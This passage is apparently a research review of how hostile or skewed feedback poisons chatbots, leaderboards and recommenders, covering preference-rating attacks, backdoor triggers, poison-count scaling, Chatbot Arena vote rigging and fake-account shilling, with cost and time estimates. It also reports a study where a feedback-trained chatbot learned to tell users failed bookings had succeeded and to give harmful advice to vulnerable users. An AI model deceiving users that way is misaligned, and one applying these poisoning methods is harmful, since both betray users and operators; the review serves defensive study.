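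The baseline was higher for false financial news, since a small model already makes things up when asked about recent markets. With 100 hostile examples among 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues' explanation is that honest ratings on other subjects do little to cancel the hostile ones. However, their largest sets had only about 10,000 examples, so applying the result to an operator with millions of ratings requires a large extrapolation.

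The free-text results for invented animals and news were much weaker. Hillel and colleagues trained the model on sets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples, of which 10% to 40% were hostile (at most 2,000 examples), and it kept giving its original answers. False claims appeared only in a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, 5,000 of them hostile, where they occurred in 16% of free-text answers.

Preference training can teach facts. When the researchers wrote the training examples themselves, pairing the plain question with the false answer, 200 examples out of 2,000 were enough to make the model give the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and 93% of free-text answers. Preferences learned in an artificial context, a request to pick one of two sentences, seem not to carry over easily to ordinary questions.

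Results also depend on the form of the test. A multiple-choice question compares the probabilities of two given answers, but in free text the model could write many things other than the false answer. A false claim could therefore become a thousand times more likely, enough to overtake the one alternative in the test, and still almost never appear unprompted.

The exception was insecure code, where the attack taught the model to switch off the check that confirms a website's identity, which would let an eavesdropper intercept the data. Hillel and colleagues argue that this was easier because the model could already write the code both ways, so the attack only had to change which version it produced more often. Another possible reason is that the hostile examples were complete, ordinary-looking programs with one altered setting, so they closely resembled what the model would write for a real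 user. Either way, the weak results for invented animals are a poor guide to attacks on behaviours the model already has.

Switching to DPO made the attack much weaker. With the same prompts and 10% hostile pairs, the model chose the false statement about invented animals either 11% of the time or 11 percentage points more often than before (the paper's wording allows both readings). It made false claims in 5% of free-text answers. These results show that DPO is not immune, but Hillel and colleagues call them comparable to KTO's, which is hard to accept when the KTO figures were 51% and 65%.

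*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes a similar shortfall with a more powerful attacker, who can supply whole training pairs. The attacker poisoned 10% of the pairs to favour negative remarks about AI whenever the subject came up. After DPO training, the models ranked the attacker's answer higher in nearly all the poisoned pairs, but the effect carried over only partly to their answers to new prompts. One suggested explanation is that DPO rewards a wider gap between the likelihoods of the two answers rather than a higher likelihood for the preferred one.

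General benchmarks showed almost none of this. Hillel and colleagues tested the models on TinyMMLU, a shortened exam covering the humanities, sciences and social sciences. Scores stayed around 60% after the attack with invented animals, compared with 63.2% before training, and rose by two points after the attack with false news. An operator who approved new versions based on these scores would have released all of these models.

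### From ratings to days

Each hostile rating requires at least one prompt. If downvoting the true answer works as well as upvoting the false one, users can give 100 hostile ratings with 100 prompts. If only upvotes work, they need about 233 prompts for a model that, like GPT-5, gives the false answer 43% of the time. The table covers both cases and assumes that each user sends 20 prompts a day at a steady pace.

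| Result in the experiments | Prompts | One user | 10 users | 100 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False news, multiple choice | 100–233 | 5–12 days | 12–28 hours | 1–3 hours |
| Insecure code, free text | 200–465 | 10–23 days | 1–2.3 days | 2–6 hours |
| False claims in 16% of free-text answers | 5,000–11,600 | 250–580 days | 25–58 days | 2.5–6 days |

The wait for the next update adds further delay. Training added little in these experiments, taking under an hour on a single high-end chip.

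A patient user could achieve the first two results at 20 prompts a day. At one minute per prompt, 233 prompts would take less than four hours if the operator does not limit ratings per account. Getting the chatbot to produce convincing free-text falsehoods would take a lone user most of a year at 20 prompts a day, even by the lower estimate. The user's ratings would then be spread over several updates even if the operator updated only every three months, and Hillel and colleagues did not test ratings spread in this way.

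The table also assumes that every hostile rating enters the training set. If the operator trained on a random tenth of the ratings, all the times would be ten times longer. Discarding requests to choose between two supplied answers might stop this version of the attack, though attackers would presumably look for less obvious ways to make the model give sometimes one answer and sometimes another.

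### When nobody is attacking

Training on user ratings can make a model more harmful even if no user intends it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024) trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users, some of whom gave high ratings to answers that were bad for them. For example, a user tempted to gamble might approve of a chatbot that encourages it.

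The researchers used other language models to play the users and score each conversation from 1 to 10. They treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on those labels with KTO. They collected new conversations with the updated model and repeated the process until the scores stopped rising.

Harmful behaviour appeared "within just a few iterations" and became more extreme as training continued. In therapy-like conversations, the model began to encourage drug use, theft and violence. When a booking tool failed, it told users that their booking had succeeded, since they could not see the error message. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters changed in similar ways.

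Williams and colleagues do not give an exact number of rounds, but their settings allow at most 20, because each round used 160 new starting situations out of 3,200 for each type of conversation. The booking experiment had four types of conversation, so each round would have produced 640 conversations and 80 ratings. If "a few" rounds means five, the model learned to mislead users about bookings from around 400 ratings, the same order of magnitude as the numbers in Hillel and colleagues' attack.

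With updates every five hours, five rounds would take about a day and the full 20 about four days. With updates every three months, five rounds would take 15 months and the full 20 five years. Collecting enough ratings is unlikely to be what limits the speed. Users in the coding-assistant study described earlier rated about one turn in 180. At that rate, 80 ratings would take about 14,400 turns, which is little traffic for a popular chatbot.

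This process needs several rounds because the training only reinforces answers that the model produces, so each version must produce slightly worse answers for the users to reward. In Hillel and colleagues' attack, one round is enough because the user puts the false answer in the prompt. A hostile group that supplies its own wording therefore has a large advantage over users who merely prefer bad answers.

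In one experiment, only 2% of the simulated therapy users rewarded harmful advice. The model learned to recognise those users from notes about their character and gave them harmful answers, while it continued to treat the other 98% properly. Ratings from the majority did not prevent this, because they concerned a different kind of user.

The model could also tell the two kinds of user apart without an obvious sign of vulnerability. In a follow-up with equal numbers of each, the notes differed only in a preference for red or blue, and the model learned to use that difference even faster. When the opening message did not distinguish the two groups, the model had to rely on the conversation and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded harm and in 20% of those with users who did not.

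None of these experiments involved an attack, although Williams and colleagues list deliberate poisoning as one reason real feedback might resemble the feedback used here. They also suggest that users could train a model to behave badly only towards people with a particular profile. In principle, a hostile group could imitate other people's profile to make the model behave badly towards them, but the experiments did not test this.

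The researchers tested two remedies:

- **Adding safety data.** They mixed examples of harmless behaviour into every round, up to 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved scores on public safety benchmarks, so the model looked safer than it was.
- **Filtering.** Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, checked each conversation and removed the harmful ones before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best everywhere. In the booking experiment, the model stopped inventing successful bookings and instead learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking if they really wanted to travel in such weather.

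The filter failed in two ways. In the booking conversations, it missed much of the harmful behaviour, even though its input included the error messages and its instructions said to treat hiding them as deception. In the therapy and political conversations, it removed most of the harmful examples, but the model still became harmful, apparently by learning from the remaining borderline cases, where the slightly worse answer got the better rating.

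Public tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) often showed little change. When only 2% of users rewarded harm, the tests showed no difference from the original model. A language model asked to judge conversations like those used in training detected the more obvious problems but missed the same kinds of problems as the filter.

The study's main weakness is that it used simulated users. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared people with simulated users and found that the simulated ones were more sycophantic from their first response and became more so during the conversation. People and the chatbot gradually encouraged each other's flattery, whereas the chatbot tended to pull back with simulated users. Real ratings are also likely to be noisier than scores from a model that follows instructions, which might slow the change. The direction of the change seems more trustworthy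 than the number of rounds it took, especially since thumbs-up votes were also a suspected cause of the GPT-4o update's flattery.

### Larger models and continuous learning

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of Hillel and colleagues' full attack on a much larger model. Their test of GPT-5 covers only the first half, in which the model produces the false answer, so it does not show what training on the ratings would do. Two studies from October 2026 come closest, one with larger models and one with continuous learning.

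Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, trained models on written feedback instead of ratings. In each step, the latest version of the model predicts an answer with and without the user's feedback, and training moves the prediction made without feedback towards the one made with it. This resembles the method of learning from users' next messages described earlier.

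The simulated users asked 20 harmful questions, which the model initially refused or answered safely. They had instructions to accept refusals and not pressure the model, and they typically praised it for its clear stance. Even so, on a separate test of 440 questions, a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters went from complying with 31% of harmful requests to as much as 64%. When the feedback was always the single word "Excellent", compliance reached 97%. Both peaks are from the worst point in training, because the researchers selected the version of the model with the highest scores on their two harm tests.

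The effect grew with model size from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, so there is little reason to assume that larger models are safer from feedback in general. Random harmless questions alone did not produce it, but mixing them with the harmful ones did not prevent it. This could be useful to an attacker, because people who ask for something dangerous and then thank the model for refusing would pass most filters as ideal users. It is unknown whether a small group could have this effect among millions of ordinary conversations.

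The fastest changes come from models that learn facts directly from what users tell them. In *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026) fed a stream of true and false claims to models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and updated the models' weights after every 16 claims. The system learned only from claims that the model found surprising, a common way to pick out new information. A lie about a familiar fact is surprising almost by definition. In the main tests, which used the smallest model, the system absorbed 99–100% of such lies and 84–93% of all lies.

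Each lie appeared only twice in the stream, whereas Hillel and colleagues needed hundreds of ratings for one subject. The system amplified the attack by storing surprising claims and training on them again alongside later batches. A whole run took 5 to 12 minutes on a laptop, or a few seconds per batch, so the drift time in such a system is essentially the time it takes to submit a claim twice.

In a further set of runs, the model also repeated lies in free text. It repeated 98% of the lies about familiar facts when asked in the original wording, but far fewer when the questions were rephrased. This fits the result from Hillel and colleagues' hand-written examples, where direct training on a claim carried over to free text far better than votes on a random choice did. The set-up favoured the attacker in one respect, because no honest user contradicted a lie about an invented person by stating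 the correct fact.

Choosing claims at random instead of by how surprising they were barely helped, as the model still absorbed 89% of the lies about familiar facts. A judge that checked every claim and was right 90% of the time reduced that share from 99.5% to 17%. Real language models were more cautious judges and also rejected many true claims that came without a source. Letting the system consult trusted sources helped further, but when the attacker planted matching sources for 30% of the lies, the system did worse than with the judge alone.

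Metales and Grabenheinrich also tested an automatic rollback, which undid an update if it damaged the model's knowledge of unrelated facts. The rollback slowed learning but didn't filter out false claims, because learning a false claim about one fact barely affects the model's knowledge of others. When half the new claims were false, a stricter version undid 94 of 100 updates, so it also blocked most of the true claims.

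## Experiments with preference data from annotators, voters and volunteers

Preference data also comes from people other than the users who rate a chatbot's answers. Operators pay annotators to compare pairs of answers, visitors to voting sites choose which of two models did better, and volunteers chat with experimental systems and flag bad replies. Hostile people can join any of these groups, but each group's task limits what they can change.

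### Annotators who flip labels

An annotator's simplest attack is to mark the worse of two answers as the better one. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHFPoison*, used such flips to make a model write longer answers, which cost the operator more to produce. They also built a backdoor that lengthened answers only when the question included a trigger word. Their method selects which pairs to flip, and in their tests it lengthened answers more than random flipping did. Two safety measures got slightly worse, while the average score from an unpoisoned reward model rose slightly, so an operator who tested only for harmful answers might have noticed nothing.

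In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train 21 open models on partly poisoned preference data. In one attack, they altered 3% of a public preference dataset by adding "What do you think?" to the prompt and rewriting the preferred answer to mention Tesla, Trump, Starbucks or immigration. After training, the phrase made the models mention the chosen subject more often, by an average of less than one percentage point in the most resistant model and 82 points in the most susceptible. Without the phrase, most models behaved almost like unpoisoned ones. Larger models were not consistently more resistant.

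In a second attack, Fu and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 3,098 pairs, 5% of another dataset, and again added the phrase. When a prompt contained it, the models' helpfulness scores fell by 21 to 58 points, but their honesty scores fell by at most 12. An annotator who compares 300 pairs a day could swap that many in about ten days. But an annotator who only chooses between answers cannot add a phrase to the prompt, so this attacker would also need some control over the prompts.

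A backdoor causes drift only if many users set it off, and the triggers that work best are rare. Llama-3-8B's mentions of Tesla rose by 97 points when the trigger was "SUDO", but by only 7 when it was "please" and 6 when it was "What do you think?" Attackers therefore have to choose between a trigger that is easy to implant and one that ordinary people will type.

### Hostile input at more than one stage

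Each stage of a chatbot's training may use data from different people. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned more than one stage of the same training process. They poisoned the data for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and then the preference data for the next stage, which used either DPO or a reward model with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. They aimed to make the model obey any harmful request that ended with "I need an honest answer, no games."

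Poisoning 90 (2%) of the 4,500 refusal examples in the fine-tuning data made the attack succeed more than 90% of the time. Clean preference training then reduced the success rate to almost zero, but the results for a small model, Qwen3 1.7B, show that some of the backdoor remained.

| Poisoned refusal examples | Poisoned preference pairs (DPO) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
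| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues treat 0.5% plus 1% as the same budget as 1.5%, but the percentages refer to different datasets. In the first stage, 0.5% is only about 22 examples, which also helped the attack reach a high success rate earlier in DPO training.

The two stages depended on each other even more when the second one used PPO. Flipping 5% of the reward model's training pairs had almost no effect by itself, but it worked in the larger models if they had already learned the backdoor during fine-tuning.

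Hostile input that seems to have had no effect may therefore reduce how much more is needed later. This could apply to the lone user from the first section, whose 200 ratings are spread over 48 updates, but the comparison is loose because Sanderson and colleagues combined different kinds of training rather than repeating updates of one kind. Clean training between the poisoned stages can also prevent the effect. When they put a clean DPO stage between fine-tuning and PPO, the poisoned reward model could no longer revive the first backdoor.

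None of the preference attacks work on training that uses no preference labels. Sanderson and colleagues point out that a hostile annotator has nothing to corrupt when GRPO uses automatic checks to score answers.

### Hostile count or hostile share

In most poisoning experiments, the number of hostile inputs and their share of the data rise together, so the results cannot show which one matters. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger followed by gibberish.

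Models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger when their training text included 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one, so a twentyfold difference in share had little effect.

Souly and colleagues found much the same when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. They fitted a formula to the results, in which n is the size of the training set and k is the number of hostile examples:

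> success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

For a success rate of 80%, k is about 30 when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000, so a hundred times as much data requires only three or four more hostile examples. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so this one is unreliable for much larger datasets.

*PoisonBench* appears to contradict this, because it reports that success depends on the poisoned share. Fu and colleagues varied that share from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the mention rate rose roughly in a straight line. For Llama-3-8B and Tesla, the fitted line gives these rates:

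| Poisoned share | Answers that mention Tesla |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06% |
| 0.1% | 0.07% |
| 1% | 0.25% |
| 3% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 79% |

But Fu and colleagues altered pairs within a dataset of fixed size, so each increase in share was also an increase in count. Their results fit either explanation. (They also conflict with the paper's claim that a minimal amount of poison can have a substantial effect, since a share of 0.1% changes almost nothing here.)

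The two studies also differ in the stage of training and in what the model has to learn. A model trained on documents or example answers learns to reproduce them directly. A model trained on preference pairs only learns to favour one answer over another, which probably takes more examples. Neither difference explains why extra clean data did so little in Souly and colleagues' tests.

A better explanation is that the clean data was irrelevant to the behaviour the attack targeted. In the Llama tests, Souly and colleagues matched each hostile example with one in which the model refused a harmful question without the trigger, then added as many as 100,000 unrelated examples. No example showed the model refusing a request that contained the trigger, so it could learn how to respond to the trigger only from the hostile examples.

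Relevant honest data had a much larger effect than unrelated data. In another test, Souly and colleagues used 90 or 180 hostile examples to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch into German after a trigger. Training it on 100 examples of German questions with English answers then cut the attack's success rate to below 30%. When all the hostile examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, it took as many as 100,000 unrelated examples to reduce the success rate to almost zero. That is about a thousand times as many, though the comparison is rough because the models and behaviours differ.

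The trigger results in *PoisonBench* are consistent with this. The attacks with "SUDO" and "please" used the same number and share of poisoned examples, but the "SUDO" attack was about 14 times as effective. Honest prompts presumably often contain "please", with answers that don't mention Tesla, and rarely contain "SUDO". This can't fully explain the difference, because "think" is also a common word and produced a rise of 57 points.

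Overall, the evidence supports the earlier suggestion that honest data dilutes an attack only if it concerns the same behaviour. The outcome then depends on the hostile share of the relevant data, as in the v/(1 − v) ceiling for averaging learners, whereas without such honest data it depends on the number of hostile data points, as in Hillel and colleagues' attack. This conclusion is less certain for preference data than for documents and example answers, because Souly and colleagues did not test ratings.

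Even where an attack's success depends on the number of hostile examples, the number found for one system may not apply to another. When Souly and colleagues varied the learning rate, which sets how far each batch moves the weights, the number needed for the attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo to succeed ranged from 20 to 90. Increasing Llama's training data a hundredfold made far less difference.

### What happens as a service grows

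Whether growth protects a service depends on whether an attack needs a fixed number of hostile ratings or a fixed share. Suppose 100 hostile users each submit 20 ratings a day, and an attack needs 250 hostile ratings under the first rule or a 3% hostile share under the second.

| Honest ratings per day | Hostile share | Time to supply 250 ratings | Does the share reach 3%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17% | 3 hours | Yes |
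| 100,000 | 2% | 3 hours | No |
| 1 million | 0.2% | 3 hours | No |

Growth gives no protection against a group of fixed size under the count rule, but under the share rule the group can no longer succeed once honest users submit more than about 65,000 ratings a day.

The number of hostile users may also grow with the service. If there were 10,000 of them, they could supply 250 ratings in under two minutes and would then only have to wait for the next update. Under the share rule, hostile and honest ratings would grow at the same rate, so the hostile share and the drift time would not change.

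All of this assumes that the operator trains on every rating. A large service might instead train on a random sample of fixed size, so the number of hostile ratings in the sample would depend on their share of all ratings collected. If each version is trained on 100,000 ratings, an attack that needs 250 hostile ones succeeds only if that share is at least about 0.25%. The group of 100 would get about 200 ratings into the sample if honest users submitted a million a day, and about 20 if they submitted ten million. Growth would then protect the service even under the count rule, but the operator would ignore most honest ratings.

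### Votes on Chatbot Arena

A public leaderboard is also a feedback-updated system, because votes change its scores. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the names. It calculates all the scores together, choosing those that best explain the recorded votes under this formula:

> probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(A's score − B's score))

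Voting-based leaderboards hide model names to stop people from voting for a favourite. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, showed that an attacker can usually recognise a model from its wording. They collected answers from 22 models and trained simple classifiers on word counts. With well-chosen prompts, the classifiers recognised most target models more than 95% of the time.

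In the basic attack, an attacker submits prompts until the target model appears and then votes for it. Huang and colleagues simulated this using records of 1.7 million real votes. The last column of the table below assumes 100 users who each send 20 prompts a day.

| Change in rank | Hostile votes | Prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 | 103 days |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 | 23 days |
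| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 | 12 days |

The attackers spend most of their time waiting for the target to appear, because the site chooses among more than a hundred models. The 3,127 votes in the first row are about 0.2% of all votes in the records but equal to 6.6% of the votes the target had already received. Here too, the relevant share is more informative than the overall one. Models that already had many votes were often harder to move.

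*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster method. Because the site calculates all the scores together, a vote between two other models can affect the target's rank. For example, an attacker can vote against the model ranked just above the target. In an idealised simulation with 20,000 new votes, the method moved targets up by about ten places, compared with four for the basic attack. The same 100 users could cast that many votes in ten days.

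The target model still rose five or six places when the site never showed it. Adding 100,000 votes from other users reduced the gain by only about one place. The gain shrank more, to between four and six places, when the attacker could not identify the models in half of the contests.

These are simulations, and as of January 2025 Chatbot Arena's operators knew of no attempt to manipulate its ranking. The site already had bot protection, limits on how often people could vote and a system for detecting suspicious users. After Huang and colleagues reported the weakness in August 2024, the operators began adding logins and reCAPTCHA, which tries to tell people from bots.

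Huang and colleagues estimate that attacking an undefended site would cost about $440, nearly all of it for building the classifier. Rejecting repeated prompts would add about $2.20 per prompt, because the attacker would have to train a new classifier for each one. At that rate, moving the fifth-ranked model to first place would cost more than $450,000. The extra cost could disappear if the target model's answers contained a watermark that the attacker could read.

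Checking how users vote is less dependable. A statistical test can flag someone who votes differently from typical visitors, but attackers can vote according to the public ranking whenever the target model isn't in the comparison. Min and colleagues made about a fifth of the votes in one version of their attack ordinary ones, which cut detection to 20% and reduced the gain by less than 15%. They also tried discarding votes for any model with less than a 30% chance of winning, based on existing scores. The target still gained six or seven places, and this filter also discards honest votes for a weaker model that gave the better answer.

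### Helpers and trolls in Meta's public chats

Meta has studied hostile users in real conversations as well as in simulations. In August 2022 it opened a chatbot, BlenderBot 3, to adults in the United States, who could give each reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) says the model would learn from this feedback in successive large batches rather than continuously.

*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes a successor trained on data from the first 15 weeks. The successor came out in June 2023, ten months after the launch, so a hostile message sent on the first day would have taken most of a year to affect a new version.

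Xu and colleagues ran a safety classifier over the messages to find hostile users. They called a conversation adversarial if the classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, a threshold they describe as relatively arbitrary. About 26% of conversations exceeded it. Paid reviewers then judged samples of the chatbot's replies.

| | Standard conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
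| Replies without feedback that reviewers called good | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Replies with a thumbs-up that reviewers called good | 91.7% | 80.9% |

Even in adversarial conversations, replies that got a thumbs-up were somewhat more likely to be good. People who insult a chatbot or try to provoke it do not necessarily rate its answers dishonestly, so the share of abusive conversations is a poor estimate of the share of dishonest ratings. Users in standard conversations also gave unreliable feedback at times. They flagged some replies as inappropriate, and reviewers judged 44% of those replies to be good.

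Despite the trolls, 94.4% of the new model's replies were good, compared with 85.3% of the old model's. The new model was trained on both user feedback and labels from paid reviewers, so the improvement does not show how much hostile input the filtering removed.

In a controlled experiment, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using labels from simulated "helpers" and "trolls" (*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*). When all the users were helpers, the classifier misclassified 4% of test messages. When half the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time, the error rate rose to 31%.

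Their best filter split the data into parts and predicted the labels in each part with a model trained on the others. It first dropped all data from users whose labels disagreed with the predictions too often. It then removed individual examples from the remaining users where the label and the prediction disagreed. This second step matters because a troll who lies 80% of the time also supplies some correct labels.

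The table compares this filter with simpler ones. The last column covers what Ju and colleagues call gaslight trolls, who submit only hard-to-recognise unsafe messages and label them all safe.

| Filter | Error rate with ordinary trolls | Error rate with gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious examples | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 23% | 38% |
| Remove suspicious users, then suspicious examples | 12% | 28% |
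| Remove every hostile example (perfect knowledge) | 8% | 5% |

Against ordinary trolls, the two-step filter recovered 19 of the 23 percentage points that perfect removal would have. Against gaslight trolls, all three filters made the classifier worse. Ju and colleagues suggest this is partly because the training data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages. Users who consistently upvote subtly harmful chatbot answers could cause the same problem, unless the operator adds some reliable labels of its own.

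These tests were small, with 200 messages per training set and about ten from each user. Ju and colleagues also tried their approach on 527 real messages to BlenderBot 3, where a user's other messages again helped identify trolling. That test measured only detection, and they did not study whether errors would build up over repeated rounds of training.

To estimate roughly how filtering affects drift time, suppose it worked as well on chatbot ratings as on the ordinary trolls. The two-step filter caught 83% of the trolls' hostile examples, so attackers who need 200 ratings in the training set would have to submit about 1,200. A hundred users each submitting 20 ratings a day would need about 14 hours instead of 2.4. The operator would also lose a lot of good data, because nearly half of the examples the filter removed were honest. Attackers could weaken the filter by using many accounts with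 one rating each, which would leave no history to compare with the new rating.

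## Fake users in recommender systems: simulations and live tests

Almost everything people do on a video site or in an online shop is input to its recommender, whereas chatbot users rate few answers. Hostile users therefore have many more ways to send a recommender input, and some recommenders respond to it within minutes.

### How clicks become rankings

Many recommenders store an embedding, a list of numbers adjusted during training, for each user and each item. To score an item, a simple design multiplies the user's embedding by the item's, number by number, and adds up the results. It then shows the K items with the highest scores, where K is the number of places on the screen. An item just below the cut-off is not shown, so a small rise in its score can be enough to get it recommended.

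*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes how quickly a recommender built by ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, learns from its users. When someone clicks on an item, the system combines the click with what it knew about the user and the item at that moment to make a training example. Training servers immediately use the example to update the model's weights, and every few minutes they send the embeddings that have changed to the servers that answer users. The rest of the model, a neural network shared by all users and items, changes more slowly, so ByteDance copies it to those servers only once a day, when traffic is lowest.

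Hostile clicks on one video could therefore affect that video's ranking within minutes. Changing how the system treats a whole class of videos would probably require shifting the shared network too, which would take up to a day to update. The hundred users from the first section would still need 2.4 hours to supply 200 hostile clicks on a single video, but the update would add only a few minutes before the public saw the result. Honest clicks take effect just as quickly, so a popular video could also recover quickly.

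A new video is a partial exception because Monolith, to save memory, gives an item its own embedding only after the item has appeared a minimum number of times. Attackers who promote a new video have to reach that minimum first.

ByteDance has a commercial reason to update this often. Liu, Zou and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a model scores an ad people clicked above one they ignored. On a public advertising dataset, accuracy was about 79.4% without these updates, 79.66% with updates every five hours, 79.78% with hourly updates and 79.80% with updates every half hour, so updating more than once an hour added little. In a live test on one of ByteDance's own advertising models, continuous training improved the same measure by 14% to 18%, so fresh data can matter far more than it did on the public dataset.

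Monolith, ByteDance's recommender system, saves a full copy of its training servers' weights only once a day. When a server fails, engineers restore its part of the model from the last copy, and ByteDance saw almost no loss of quality. But in the paper's example each server holds only about a thousandth of the model, so the result does not show how well the service would work if the whole model were rolled back a day.

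### Simulated attacks with fake accounts

The usual simulated attack, called shilling or profile injection, uses fake customer accounts. *IndirectAD* (2025) describes an attack on three recommenders, using data from Amazon, the games shop Steam and the film site MovieLens. The attack made the target item more visible even when fake users were only 0.05% or 0.1% of the total. The MovieLens dataset has about 6,000 users, so 0.05% is three accounts. The same share of a platform with 100 million users would be 50,000 accounts, which are much harder to create and hide.

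Attackers don't always target a single item. In *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems*, Wang and Ge (2026) designed fake profiles that widen the gap in recommendation quality between men and women. The attack worked on several types of recommender in simulation. It takes effect only after the operator retrains on the fake profiles, but attackers can test it beforehand on their own recommender. They train it on whatever data they can obtain from the platform, add fake profiles, retrain it and see how the results change.

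Attackers who do this don't have to wait for feedback, as people who rate chatbots do, but they need a platform where users' ratings are at least partly public. Private viewing histories would be much harder to copy.

### Fans who rearrange their playlists

Real users can also coordinate, without malicious intent. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, studied how fans could promote a little-known artist by adding one new song to each of their playlists. They used a public version of the system that the streaming service Deezer had deployed to all its users, and trained it on a million Spotify playlists. The test was offline and didn't affect either service.

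The model learns which songs tend to follow which. Nearly half the tracks in the dataset appear only once, so the model has very little data on what should follow them. Suppose a rare song appears in two playlists and a fan owns one of them. If the fan puts the new song straight after the rare one, the new song makes up half of the model's data on what follows the rare song. The attackers in the chatbot experiments gained the same advantage by using invented animals.

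Larger groups do better by putting the new song just before the most popular songs in their playlists. Many of the placements then occur in similar musical contexts, and together they can lift the song above the cut-off.

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner measure success as amplification:

> amplification = share of other playlists for which the system recommends the song / share of playlists that the group altered

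The table converts their results into the share of playlists reached.

| Playlists altered | Placement | Amplification | Playlists for which the system recommends the song |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (0.02%) | Random | 0 | 0% |
| 200 (0.02%) | After a rare song | 23 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | Random | 3.4 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | After a rare song | 16 | 1.6% |
| 2,000 (0.2%) | After a rare song | 11 | 2.1% |
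| 20,000 (2%) | Before a popular song | 10 | 20% |

Always putting the song in the same numbered position achieved almost nothing. The fans also need to know which songs are rare. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner collected current play counts from Spotify's website in place of the training data. A group with 1% of the playlists still got more than 85% of the full effect, and a group with 0.1% got about half.

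An amplification of 23 means each altered playlist leads to recommendations for about 23 others. If that held on a service with a billion playlists, 200 fans would reach about 4,600 playlists, or 0.0005%. That would matter to an unknown artist but barely count as drift. The experiments used only one dataset size, so they do not show whether amplification would stay the same on a larger service.

The playlist edits have no effect until the operator retrains, because the old model was not trained on the new song and cannot recommend it. Two hundred fans could edit their playlists in an evening, so the drift time is almost entirely the wait for the next version. The average wait would be about 12 hours with daily retraining and about two weeks with monthly retraining. The effect was also weaker when Baumann and Mendler-Dünner stopped training early, so a light update might produce a smaller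 effect than a full one.

Ordinary quality checks would probably miss the campaign. Even when the group controlled more than 3% of playlists, its song displaced a relevant recommendation in fewer than 15% of its appearances. The losses were spread across artists of all levels of popularity.

The fans may count as an adversarial user population, but they are not necessarily in the wrong, because the unaltered system gave 80% of its recommendations to 10% of artists. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that a famous artist, or one person with many playlists, could use the same method. A filter strict enough to prevent this might also remove activity from real fans who are simply enthusiastic about a new song.

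### Fake co-visits on live platforms

Some recommenders count co-visits, in which the same person visits two items close together in time. *Understanding the Manipulation on Recommender Systems through Web Injection* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of one person watching two YouTube videos within ten minutes. If many people visit items A and B together, the site recommends B beside A.

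Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, attacked this kind of system on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. Popular items have many co-visits with everything, so a recommender has to correct for popularity. A simple way is:

> similarity of A and B = co-visits of A and B / (views of A × views of B)

In the list beside A, the views of A are the same for every candidate. The ranking therefore depends on the fraction of B's views that came together with A. Suppose B needs a fraction r to enter the list, and has W views so far, of which c came with A. Each fake co-visit adds one to both numbers, so:

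> fake co-visits needed = (r × W − c) / (1 − r)

If r is 5% and B has no co-visits with A, B needs 106 fake co-visits if it has 2,000 views and about 52,600 if it has a million. A new video whose only views are fake co-visits has a fraction of 100%, so similarity alone would not keep it out of the list. Recommenders of this kind therefore also require a minimum number of views. Real platforms use other signals as well, but the formula explains why obscure items take far fewer fake co-visits to promote.

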